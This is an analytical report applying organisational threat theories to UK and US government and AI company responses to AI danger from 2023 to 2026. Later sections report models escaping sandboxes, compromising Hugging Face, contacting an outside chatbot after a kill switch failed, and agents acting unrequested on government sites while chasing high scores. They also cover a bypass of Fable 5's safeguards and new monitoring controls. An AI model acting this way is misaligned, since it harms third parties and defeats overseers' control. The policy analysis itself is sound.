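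Burnham's response fits the older theories better than Sunak's. He took more control of AI decisions and spent more money, and the government's legal plans relied on a bill about cyberattacks. But he also wanted other countries and independent experts to help check developers.

### Applying the four questions

The table applies the report's four questions to the three periods from 2023 to 2025.

| Question | March 2023: opportunity | Late 2023: threat | Early 2025: opportunity |
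|---|---|---|---|
| How many options? | Several, with a legal duty held in reserve | Testing and research; no binding rules | More ways to support growth; binding rules delayed |
| Who decided? | A department, after wide consultation | The prime minister, in close contact with AI companies | Ministers, on the advice of one investor |
| How new? | New principles for existing regulators | A new kind of public body | Some new instruments, such as the zones |
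| How easy to revise? | Easy by design | Easy, because no law fixed the institute's role | Investment hard to reverse; the institute easy to change |

Threat-rigidity theory correctly predicts that control would become more centralised in late 2023, but wrongly predicts that the government would fall back on familiar responses. Sunak took the lead personally, and company heads had unusual access to him, but the result was a body that no other state had. Some of its methods were less new. Its founders noted that several of their ideas for sharing information had parallels in cybersecurity, nuclear power and food safety. The voluntary approach was also familiar, since it matched the government's reluctance to legislate in the white paper.

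Britain's response may have been novel because ministers believed they had time and some control. ChatGPT had surprised them, but it did not require an answer within hours, as an attack would. If they did believe this, the theory's conditions for rigidity were only partly present. Alternatively, Sunak may simply have wanted Britain to lead on a subject that no other government had claimed. Without the cabinet papers, nobody can tell how many alternatives he considered.

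Ministers could create the institute in months because they did not need a law. For the same reason, their successors could change its name and agenda without asking Parliament. Setting it up by statute would have taken longer but made its agenda harder to narrow.

Framing AI as an opportunity in 2025 gave ministers more options for promoting growth, including a data library and planning zones that the 2023 white paper had not offered. Public investment in computing was not new. Donelan had already cited £900 million for it in March 2023, which counts against Gilbert's claim that only a sense of threat frees money. On safety, the 2025 plan mainly changed priorities. The government kept the institute, put off binding rules and introduced no other way to make companies cooperate.

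### Rival explanations

Sunak was prime minister before and after the first shift, so a change of government cannot explain it. A change of government only partly explains the second, because Labour's manifesto promised stricter rules than the Conservatives had, which gave reason to expect more talk of danger in 2025. The more alarmed language of late 2026 came from the same party under a new leader.

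Critch and Luke see the changes as part of a longer swing between reducing risk and maximizing growth. They trace the hopeful view to Theresa May's 2017 industrial strategy and group the Johnson and Sunak governments together as more cautious. This grouping obscures how much Sunak's government changed its position during 2023.

The main dispute about 2025 is whether Britain was following the United States. Rachovitsa says it was, and notes that both governments refused to sign the Paris statement and later proposed renaming the international network of AI safety institutes, a change the other members rejected. Critch and Luke answer that Labour's growth policy is enough to explain the refusal. Kyle had commissioned the opportunities plan in the government's first months, before Donald Trump returned to office, and ministers were loosening regulation in other areas too.

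The timing supports Critch and Luke's account of the plan and Rachovitsa's account of the renaming. Renaming a small research body would do little for growth, but it could help relations with Trump. Britain still did not align fully with the United States. Rachovitsa records that it helped lead the network's second and third joint testing exercises, in which the United States took no part. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) likewise describes Britain as less cautious than the European Union but more willing to address risks than the United States.

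New evidence about the models best explains the alarm of 2023, at least as a trigger, because ChatGPT and its successors displayed abilities that ministers had not expected. That evidence does not explain why ministers returned to describing AI as an opportunity. In 2025 about 100 experts, working under Yoshua Bengio with British government support, published an international report that listed loss of control among the risks of AI. The report gave ministers no reason to worry less, yet their public language became more hopeful.

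Evidence mattered again in 2026, when Burnham gave his warning after AI agents had attacked government systems in several countries. He also told MPs there was evidence that AI had assisted a cyberattack on Britain's work and pensions department the week before, though the investigation was still under way. The institute that Sunak set up during the earlier alarm over AI gave Burnham much of the technical case for his warning.

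## The United States from 2025 to 2026

British ministers changed how they described AI without taking new powers. The Trump administration had strong powers available, and within a year it went from promising to free AI companies from regulation to barring foreigners everywhere from using two American models. The turning point was Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a model that could find and exploit hidden software flaws by itself.

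### A race to be won

On 23 July 2025 the White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, which presented AI as a contest for global dominance. The plan promised gains in industry, science and military strength, and the main danger it described was China winning that contest. It proposed removing rules that slowed developers, speeding up permits for data centers, and selling allies complete packages of American chips, models and software.

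The plan also assigned the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, to evaluate advanced models for national security risks such as help with cyberattacks. Like British officials in early 2023, American officials already knew about the danger that later alarmed them, but made it a minor part of their policy.

In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind a Biden administration export control rule that covered AI model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The department said the rule "would have stifled American innovation", as quoted in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

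### Mythos and the head start for defenders

Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 but did not release it to the public. Through a program called Project Glasswing, it gave selected companies access so that they could fix their own software first. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) report in *The Next Mythos Moments* that some of these companies then warned that the model could undermine the security of critical infrastructure. Even David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser and a critic of AI "doomers", conceded that these risks were "more on the real side".

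Officials considered quite different remedies. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, proposed that developers prove a model safe before release, as drug companies do with medicines. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, calls this a "brief flirtation" with licensing. By May the White House had drafted an order for a voluntary review lasting up to 90 days. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but pulled out hours beforehand. According to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), he said he did not want to threaten America's lead over China.

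Trump signed a revised version of the order on 2 June. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, found two notable changes from the draft. The signed order limited the review to 30 days, though some in the industry had wanted 14, and it formally included the commerce secretary among the officials to consult. Sean Cooksey of BGR, formerly counsel to Vice President JD Vance, judged that Sacks had succeeded in delaying the order but had ultimately lost, because Trump signed "practically the same document".

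The full text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out the review process. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which systems are "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before it goes to other "trusted partners", whom the government and the developer choose together. A clearinghouse led by the Treasury Department coordinates efforts to find software flaws and distribute fixes. Trump also told officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools.

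Ferren and Nguyen, in *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, explain the order as an attempt to create a cybersecurity "window of opportunity". Attackers will eventually have models as capable as Mythos, but if defenders get one first, they can find and repair the worst flaws before attackers learn to exploit them. This account of the danger included a remedy and a deadline, so officials could see the same model as both a threat and an advantage.

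The size of the head start explains some of the argument over how long the review should be. Ferren's later article for the Council on Foreign Relations, *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War* (2026), cites estimates that China's leading models are three to eight months behind America's. If the lead is three months, a 90-day review would use up all of it before any hospital or bank could start work, while a 30-day review would leave two months. If the lead is eight months, defenders would have about five months after the longer review and seven after the shorter one. A longer review might find more dangers, but it would also shorten the period the order was meant to exploit.

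Ferren doubted that defenders could make full use of the time. He argued that finding flaws is often easier than fixing them, because school districts and water plants struggle to install even routine patches. The government had also cut its own cybersecurity workforce. He suggested that the Treasury Department got a leading role partly because it was one of the few agencies with enough capacity left.

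### The order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a more capable model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners. Fable 5 went to the public, with safeguards meant to stop people from using it for cyberattacks. Researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, then found a way around some of those safeguards.

On 12 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the concern to White House officials, and the president agreed with it, according to PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*. An official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) said the administration first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release and failed. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, requiring a license before any foreign national could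 access either model. The requirement applied to foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees.

Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 pm and had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, although the order was aimed only at foreigners.

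The government gave several reasons for the export controls. In the letter, which Reuters saw, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models (Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). Officials told Anthropic they were worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported that someone had gained unauthorized access to Mythos, though it was unclear who or how. The administration also blamed the company's attitude, as the title of Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* indicates.

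Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the reported method had exposed only minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. The company supported a government power to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set by law, with clear rules and technical evidence. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested and approved Fable 5 before its release. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company. Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the problem, so the outside support carries more weight than its own tests.

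### Which agency acted, and under what law

The Commerce Department acted through its Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls on products with both civilian and military uses. Some coverage got this wrong. Berger (2026), in *Five Eyes Warns of AI Threat, Urges Companies to Adopt AI*, credited the State Department. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another law firm's analysis, identifies the two legal grounds that Lutnick gave:

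- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which lets the department tell a company that it needs a license when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence.

The department fairly regularly sends private notices known as "is-informed" letters, usually to companies selling chips or chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. The letter to Anthropic put these notices to a new use by covering every foreign person in the world, although the military intelligence rule concerns a list of specific countries. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never before used the 2018 act's power over emerging technologies.

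The department's authority was also doubtful because most people use AI models remotely. If a company gives a Canadian engineer in Seattle the secret design of a controlled machine, American law can treat this as an export to Canada. But an engineer who types a question into Fable 5 receives an answer, not the model's weights or code. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau had said that remote use of software, without a transfer of technology or source code, is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests some legislators thought it lacked that power.

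Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers how the government might answer. Through distillation, a foreign company can send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own system on the replies, so access might eventually reveal the technology. But a skilled programmer can also reconstruct something like the source code of an ordinary finished program, and the rules do not treat giving such a program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. On 23 June, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers.

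Critics called the order a licensing system by another name, ten days after Trump signed an order that seemed to rule one out. The two orders do not formally conflict, because the 2 June order says only that its section on frontier models does not authorize a mandatory license. It does not stop an agency from requiring one under a different law.

### Allied reactions and the return of access

Allied governments learned that they could lose access to an American model overnight. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, warned against relying too much on American providers (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*). At the G7 meeting in France on 17 June, President Emmanuel Macron discussed ways to deploy the most advanced models abroad through trusted partners (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's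 AI Models*). The 2025 plan depended on allies buying American AI, so their doubts damaged one of its main aims.

On 22 June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform cyberattacks within months. They urged companies to use AI in their defenses. The American order still kept citizens of the other four countries from using Anthropic's newest models, although Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release.

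On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organizations to use Mythos 5 again and lifted the ban on Anthropic's foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his letter, which reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first because the government was now choosing its users.

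Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to the public the next day. In return, the company promised to look for security risks and address them, work with the government on standards for future releases, and report malicious activity. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company had also trained a new safeguard that blocked the reported method in more than 99% of cases but refused more harmless requests. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls, and lawyers at Spencer Fane point out that he gave no criteria for doing so and no way to appeal.

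### Whether the facts had changed

The same president responded in two very different ways to closely related models within ten days. Officials first saw the models' hacking skill as a head start for defenders, then as a weapon for foreign spies. This would be a good test of how framing affects government responses only if the facts stayed the same over those ten days.

The facts about what the models could do changed little. Officials had known since April that Mythos was dangerous in the wrong hands. Anthropic says it warned at Fable 5's launch that no safeguard was likely to be perfect. In its later tests, several older and weaker models could reproduce what Amazon's researchers had obtained. It also reports that CAISI's researchers examined the safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong.

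The facts about who could use the models changed more. Fable 5's release gave the public a version of the new model protected mainly by its safeguards, so a report that someone could bypass them mattered more than it would have a week earlier. If outsiders had also reached the restricted Mythos, the head start might already have shrunk. Ferren lists the weakness in Fable 5's safeguards and the unauthorized access to Mythos as the reported reasons for the reversal. Each explains only half of the order, because each concerned only one of the two models.

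The way the dispute ended leaves it unclear how much unauthorized access mattered. Anthropic's new safeguard fixed the problem in Fable 5 but would not stop someone who had obtained access to Mythos. Lutnick wrote that the department had evaluated "diversion risks" and found appropriate safeguards in place, but he did not publicly explain what those safeguards were. If Chinese access to Mythos was the main worry, either officials resolved it privately or it was less serious than they had feared.

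Hostility to Anthropic is another possible explanation. In February, the Pentagon had labeled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. But in late June, OpenAI also limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to approved customers at the government's request. That counts against hostility as the only motive, although Anthropic received a legal order with a threat of criminal penalties rather than a request.

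### The two responses compared

The contrast is clearer in how officials made the two decisions.

| Question | Executive order, 2 June | Restrictions, 12 June |
|---|---|---|
| How many options? | Several: licensing, and voluntary reviews of different lengths | A requested pause, then a worldwide license requirement |
| Who decided? | The president, after open disagreement among advisers and lobbying by companies | A few senior officials and the president, in a day |
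| How new? | A new review process and clearinghouse | An established kind of letter, used on an AI model for the first time |
| How easy to revise? | Easy, because the review is voluntary and rests on an order | Easy for the commerce secretary; no set way for others to seek a change |

The June restrictions fit the threat-rigidity thesis fairly well. Officials consulted fewer people, moved the decision to the top and used a tool that the Commerce Department already knew, although its target and scope were new. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and had not needed to (S&P Global, 2026).

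A shortage of time and preparation explains the same pattern without fear. Trump had given agencies 60 days to build the new review process, so it was not due until the start of August. When the warning arrived on 12 June, officials had no agreed test for how serious a weakness was and no procedure for pausing a release, but they had the power to send letters about exports. A calm official with the same tools and few hours to act might also have sent one.

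A response that one official can easily revise can also be unpredictable for everyone else. Lutnick loosened the restrictions after two weeks, which is very fast for a government, but Anthropic had no published standard to meet and its customers had no say. On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives asked him in a letter what evidence he had relied on, whether other models had the same ability and who could restore access (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

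### The argument over reactive directives

Ferren wants governments and AI companies to decide together when to restrict a model, "transparently and consistently, not through reactive directives". He argues that the restrictions wasted time that defenders should have spent repairing software. Approved American organizations were without Mythos 5 for 14 days, about a sixth of a three-month lead. The loss may have been smaller, because Anthropic said its other models were unaffected.

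Leicht and Phillips-Robins, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, worry about the precedent. When civilian agencies cannot respond to a new danger, they argue, leaders turn to security agencies, which tend toward secrecy and central control. Hurried decisions also depend on what officials happen to hear about, so a developer that finds a dangerous ability in its own model might keep quiet for fear of a shutdown.

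The administration argues that it faced an immediate risk and had first asked the company to act. Kessler denied that the decision rested on a phone call and said the government makes its own assessments of advanced models. Officials told Politico that export controls were "a last resort", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Kessler also thought the episode would make the voluntary review work better, since companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal". A voluntary system may well need a penalty, because a company in a hurry could otherwise ignore it.

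The case for a short pause is stronger than the case for the order Lutnick gave. If foreign spies were about to gain Mythos-level hacking ability, waiting weeks for a new regulation would have been foolish. But pausing only the public version, Fable 5, would have dealt with the reported weakness and let vetted defenders keep Mythos 5. The 26 June letter restored much of their access while Fable 5 stayed restricted, so a narrower response was possible. A brief halt to both models was easier to justify if unauthorized access to Mythos was the pressing problem, but the government has not publicly shown that it was.

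### Three designs for the same alarm

By the autumn, members of Congress had proposed different ways to control advanced models. *A Warning for Frontier AI Model Governance* (Kristoffersen and Fidler, 2026), written for the legal site Lawfare, compares who would hold power under three of them.

| Bill | Sponsors | Who would hold the power |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | The secretary of homeland security could slow or halt frontier models |
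| Kennedy's kill switch bill | John Kennedy (Republican) | Private actors would control an emergency switch |
| FRONTIER Act | Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) | The Commerce Department and independent auditors |

The Lieu–Moran bill centralizes the decision most. One cabinet member could stop a model quickly, which would help if an AI system were attacking hospitals, but a mistaken or politically motivated secretary could also stop a safe one. Kennedy's bill, which the Senate blocked on 16 September, gives control of the switch to private actors, who probably know the system best but may lose money by using it. The FRONTIER Act divides authority between a department and outside auditors, and its supporters argue that AI governance should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus". Auditors could add expertise that a department lacks, but more participants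 may slow the response to an emergency.

The same alarm therefore produced both centralized and dispersed designs. Lieu and Obernolte are the clearest comparison, because both signed the June letter asking Lutnick for his evidence and criteria. Both objected to how one official had used his power, but Lieu then proposed giving a strong power to another official, while Obernolte proposed sharing it with auditors. Party does not explain the difference, since each House bill has one Democratic and one Republican sponsor. Neither bill proves that alarm leaves legislators open-minded, because members also choose designs for other reasons, such as which committee will handle the bill. But the legislators had months to write their bills, much longer than the hours that officials dealing with Anthropic had.

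Kristoffersen and Fidler warn that "cybersecurity" can become a substitute for reasoning about hard policy choices. Like other security labels, the word can make it seem settled who should decide and how much the public should know, even though legislators still have to debate both. For example, an official might say that a test must stay secret because it concerns cybersecurity, without explaining why the standard for passing it must be secret too.

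The June executive order shows that the word can also narrow the subject. Under the order, the NSA's director tests a model's hacking ability to decide whether it needs special treatment. A model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a pathogen would not qualify. Leicht and Phillips-Robins expect biological risks to be harder to handle than Mythos, because a company can repair software in weeks but a country needs much longer to develop vaccines and stockpile protective equipment. Officials who prepare only for the latest threat could use up the time they need to prepare for the next one.

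### Talks with China

Alarm also led to some cooperation. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). If a model escaped its developer's control in one country and attacked computers in the other, the first government could use the channel to explain what had happened before its rival took the attack for an act of war. The channel addresses the danger that an uncontrolled model poses to both countries, whereas in June Lutnick had treated foreign access as the danger.

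Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. In *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while according to the Chinese account, AI should remain "always under human control". The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

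The two leaders wrote down so little that they remained almost completely free to change their minds. That is a weakness if the AI race is a trust dilemma, because each country needs evidence that the other is slowing down. Neither government can check whether the other is keeping a promise to keep humans involved unless they have agreed which decisions it covers and what evidence would show a breach. A short written definition and a shared procedure for reporting incidents would bind both sides only slightly, but would give each a specific commitment to hold the other to.

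## How AI companies have responded to danger

Since late 2022 the leaders of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have faced three kinds of danger: rival products, outsiders who might copy or misuse a model, and the behavior of their own models. The theories predict that a rival will lead executives to take risks, while a model that escapes its controls will make them fall back on familiar procedures and bring staff into conflict with their leaders. Misuse by outsiders threatens both money and control, so its predicted effects are less clear.

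Leaders' statements from before they acted are the best evidence of how they saw a danger, because people tend to adjust their later explanations to fit what they did.

### The code reds at Google and OpenAI

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google already had a similar system, LaMDA, but had not turned it into a general product. CNBC reported that Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, told staff in December that Google was moving more cautiously than a start-up because a chatbot's wrong answers carried more "reputational risk" for the company.

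In December 2022, The New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, had moved several groups, including research and trust and safety teams, onto new AI products, though he later denied issuing a code red himself. In January 2023 the newspaper reported that the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, had joined strategy meetings. Google also planned to "recalibrate" the risk it would accept and to speed up its fairness reviews. It announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February. An advertisement showed Bard making a mistake about a space telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day.

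Prospect theory explains Google's behavior fairly well. The company took a risk it had recently refused when holding back began to look like the way to lose. But Bard was not very new, since it ran on a version of LaMDA and had the same format as ChatGPT. In April 2023 Pichai made a bigger change by merging Google's two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, under Demis Hassabis. The merger centralized research and would be hard to undo. ChatGPT probably hastened it, although Pichai had a reason to merge the laboratories anyway, since they competed for the same computing power.

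OpenAI declared its own code red on 1 December 2025, two weeks after Google released Gemini 3. In an earlier memo reported by The Information, Sam Altman had warned staff that Google's progress could bring "economic headwinds". According to The Wall Street Journal, he postponed work on advertising, shopping and health agents, and a personal assistant called Pulse. He encouraged staff to transfer temporarily to the ChatGPT team and set up a daily call for the people responsible for improving ChatGPT. OpenAI had a set system for ranking urgent problems as yellow, orange or red.

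OpenAI's code red looks more like threat-rigidity than gambling, because the company cut projects, supervised the rest more closely and worked harder on the product it knew best. Google and OpenAI may have reacted differently to similar threats because OpenAI had the most popular chatbot to fall back on, while Google had no popular one. OpenAI released a new model, GPT-5.2, ten days after the code red, but Fidji Simo, who ran its applications business, said it had been in development for months. The narrower focus was brief, as OpenAI announced in January that it would start testing advertisements.

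### Safety promises that depended on rivals

Competition also changed what companies promised to do about safety. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its policy on severe risks to say that it might "adjust" its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones (*OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements*, 2025). It promised not to do this lightly and to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

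Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy, first published in 2023, had committed the company to pause if its models' abilities outran its safety measures. Supporters of such policies hoped they would force companies to develop protections in time. The new version separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, on the ground that a single developer can do only so much. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that it would not help anyone if Anthropic stopped training while competitors raced ahead.

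The critical commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* identifies the main change as Anthropic no longer promising to withhold a potentially unsafe model if another company has released one first. Many outsiders thought the company had broken its word, and some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything.

Kaplan's argument applies best to a long pause, which could leave the least careful developers in the lead, and less well to a short one. OpenAI later twice stopped some of its most advanced training on its own and remained among the leading developers. The critics are right that a pledge to pause matters most when it is hard to keep. But if Anthropic's leaders had already decided that they would not stop alone, the old pledge would have misled anyone who relied on it.

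Alarm about AI did not lead to a stricter policy here. A month before the revision, Amodei published a 20,000-word essay on the technology's imminent dangers, which Jeremy Kahn discusses in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity* (2026). Fear of AI was a reason to keep the pledge, but fear of leaving AI to rivals was a reason to drop it. Dropping the pledge made it easier for Anthropic to change course, which counts as flexibility on the four questions even though many people thought it made the company less safe.

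### Limits on Fable 5's users and the hold on new models

Anthropic's first attempt to restrict who could use Fable 5 for certain purposes lasted two days. According to gentic.news, a small site that credits Wired, the model's system card (a document describing its tests and limits) described a policy of limiting answers to researchers who asked about developing advanced language models, without telling them. The policy was probably meant to make it harder for others to build competing systems with Fable 5.

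Because Anthropic had hidden the restriction, a researcher measuring what Fable 5 could do might have recorded the weakened answers as the model's real ability. On 11 June Anthropic apologized and kept the restriction but stopped hiding it. It would now visibly pass flagged requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, and tell developers who connect their software to its models why a request was refused. The next day the Commerce Department's restrictions led the company to switch Fable 5 off altogether.

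By autumn Anthropic was dealing with misuse more openly. In September Amodei listed cyberattacks and bioterrorism among the main risks of AI. In November he announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes him saying the filters were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. Anthropic had also limited its employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring.

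Holding a model back was a familiar response for Anthropic. Amodei had said in October that the company kept Mythos back for four months, according to *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic's race to the top* (Constantin, 2026). This response suited the danger from Fable 5, because its weak filter had alarmed officials and Anthropic can improve a filter more easily before a model has millions of users than afterwards.

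### OpenAI's two pauses

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models had escaped their isolated testing environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company also moved resources toward safety.

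OpenAI's leaders presented the problem as extending beyond their own company. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*, chief scientist Jakob Pachocki spoke of an "incredible feeling of urgency", partly to prepare for similar developments elsewhere. OpenAI also judged its risk policy, written largely in December 2023, obsolete for models that can hack by themselves.

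OpenAI kept selling its most capable products. On 1 September it classed its new model Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first model it had placed at that level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model could, with the right tools, find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. OpenAI released Astra with stronger safeguards, and demand was so heavy that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. George and colleagues expected an organization that fears for both its resources and its control to respond in two ways at once. OpenAI did so within a fortnight, by slowing some of its training and then launching Astra.

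A second escape followed on 20 September, when a research model in a restricted environment gained limited internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch failed* (2026) reports that monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

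OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. The public learned of the pause on 25 September, a few hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had taken actions nobody requested on federal websites during the summer. OpenAI's report links the pause to a model's escape, though the timing could lead many readers to take it for a reaction to the website incidents. The company planned to train a replacement from scratch instead of continuing with the escaped model.

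On 28 September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe, and the aviation and nuclear industries already use them. OpenAI called its proposed standard an aspiration and accepted that it would be hard to make the arguments as rigorous for AI. On 16 November, it announced that four outside groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would assess its work from inside the company (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

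Two days later, OpenAI set out its new controls in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Frontier training now runs without live internet access. Staff must complete a review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before release. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order, but this doesn't include the time before someone gives the order. CPO Magazine describes a rule that helps at that earlier stage by requiring the company to shut down a process if an investigator cannot establish in time that an alert is false.

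These changes only partly fit threat-rigidity theory. OpenAI centralized control over running jobs, as the theory predicts. But it also gave outsiders more access to information, whereas the theory predicts that threatened leaders will consult fewer people. A company can centralize control over running jobs without leaving every other decision to a small group.

Containment was the most familiar part of the response, but it does not remove the cause of the behavior. Redwood Research, an outside group that OpenAI consulted, concluded that the agents were pursuing high scores, not following a longer-term scheme, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both partly blamed the tasks and rewards they used in reinforcement learning. A better sandbox limits what a score-seeking model can reach, while different training might stop it from doing whatever it takes to get a high score. Starting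 a new run with alignment improvements was an attempt to change the training in this way.

Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI expects to pause again as new problems emerge. Stopping a frontier run was unusual in August, but it may become routine. Routine pauses would help the company react quickly to another escape, but they would help less with a danger that develops without setting off an alert.

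### Anthropic's delay and its 14-day wait

Anthropic's framing before it acted is unusually clear because Amodei published it. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that developers had to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. He described a large gain and a large danger, and believed that people could affect both.

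On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced several measures. Headlines ran some of them together, but they applied to different stages:

- Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January.
- It paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved.
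- As an experiment, it would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model to research more capable ones.

*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that dozens of technical employees had already transferred to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and that Anthropic was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders. Like OpenAI, Anthropic had also brought in outside evaluators with access similar to that of employees.

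Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted Anthropic's 14-day pretraining delay. If so, the delay is the closest example here of a response to a forecast instead of an event. Threat-rigidity theory predicts more rigidity after an event, and the comparison with OpenAI slightly supports this prediction. OpenAI mostly strengthened containment and monitoring, while Anthropic tried to slow a process that had not yet gone out of control. But Anthropic's agents had broken into the systems of three organizations that summer, so its leaders were not responding to forecasts alone.

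Amodei's mixed frame resembles that of the German chief executives whom Plambeck and Weber studied, who took broader and more novel action when they saw both danger and gain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts, without much argument, that good choices can make the risks very small. Amodei's optimism supports many precautions but not the strongest one, a complete pause. He rejects a pause partly because of AI's benefits and partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first.

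### How much time the measures buy

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated the effect of the pretraining delay the day after Amodei announced it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or 5% to 7% of a six-week delay, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is small because Anthropic's staff can still improve training methods and run experiments on existing models during the delay.

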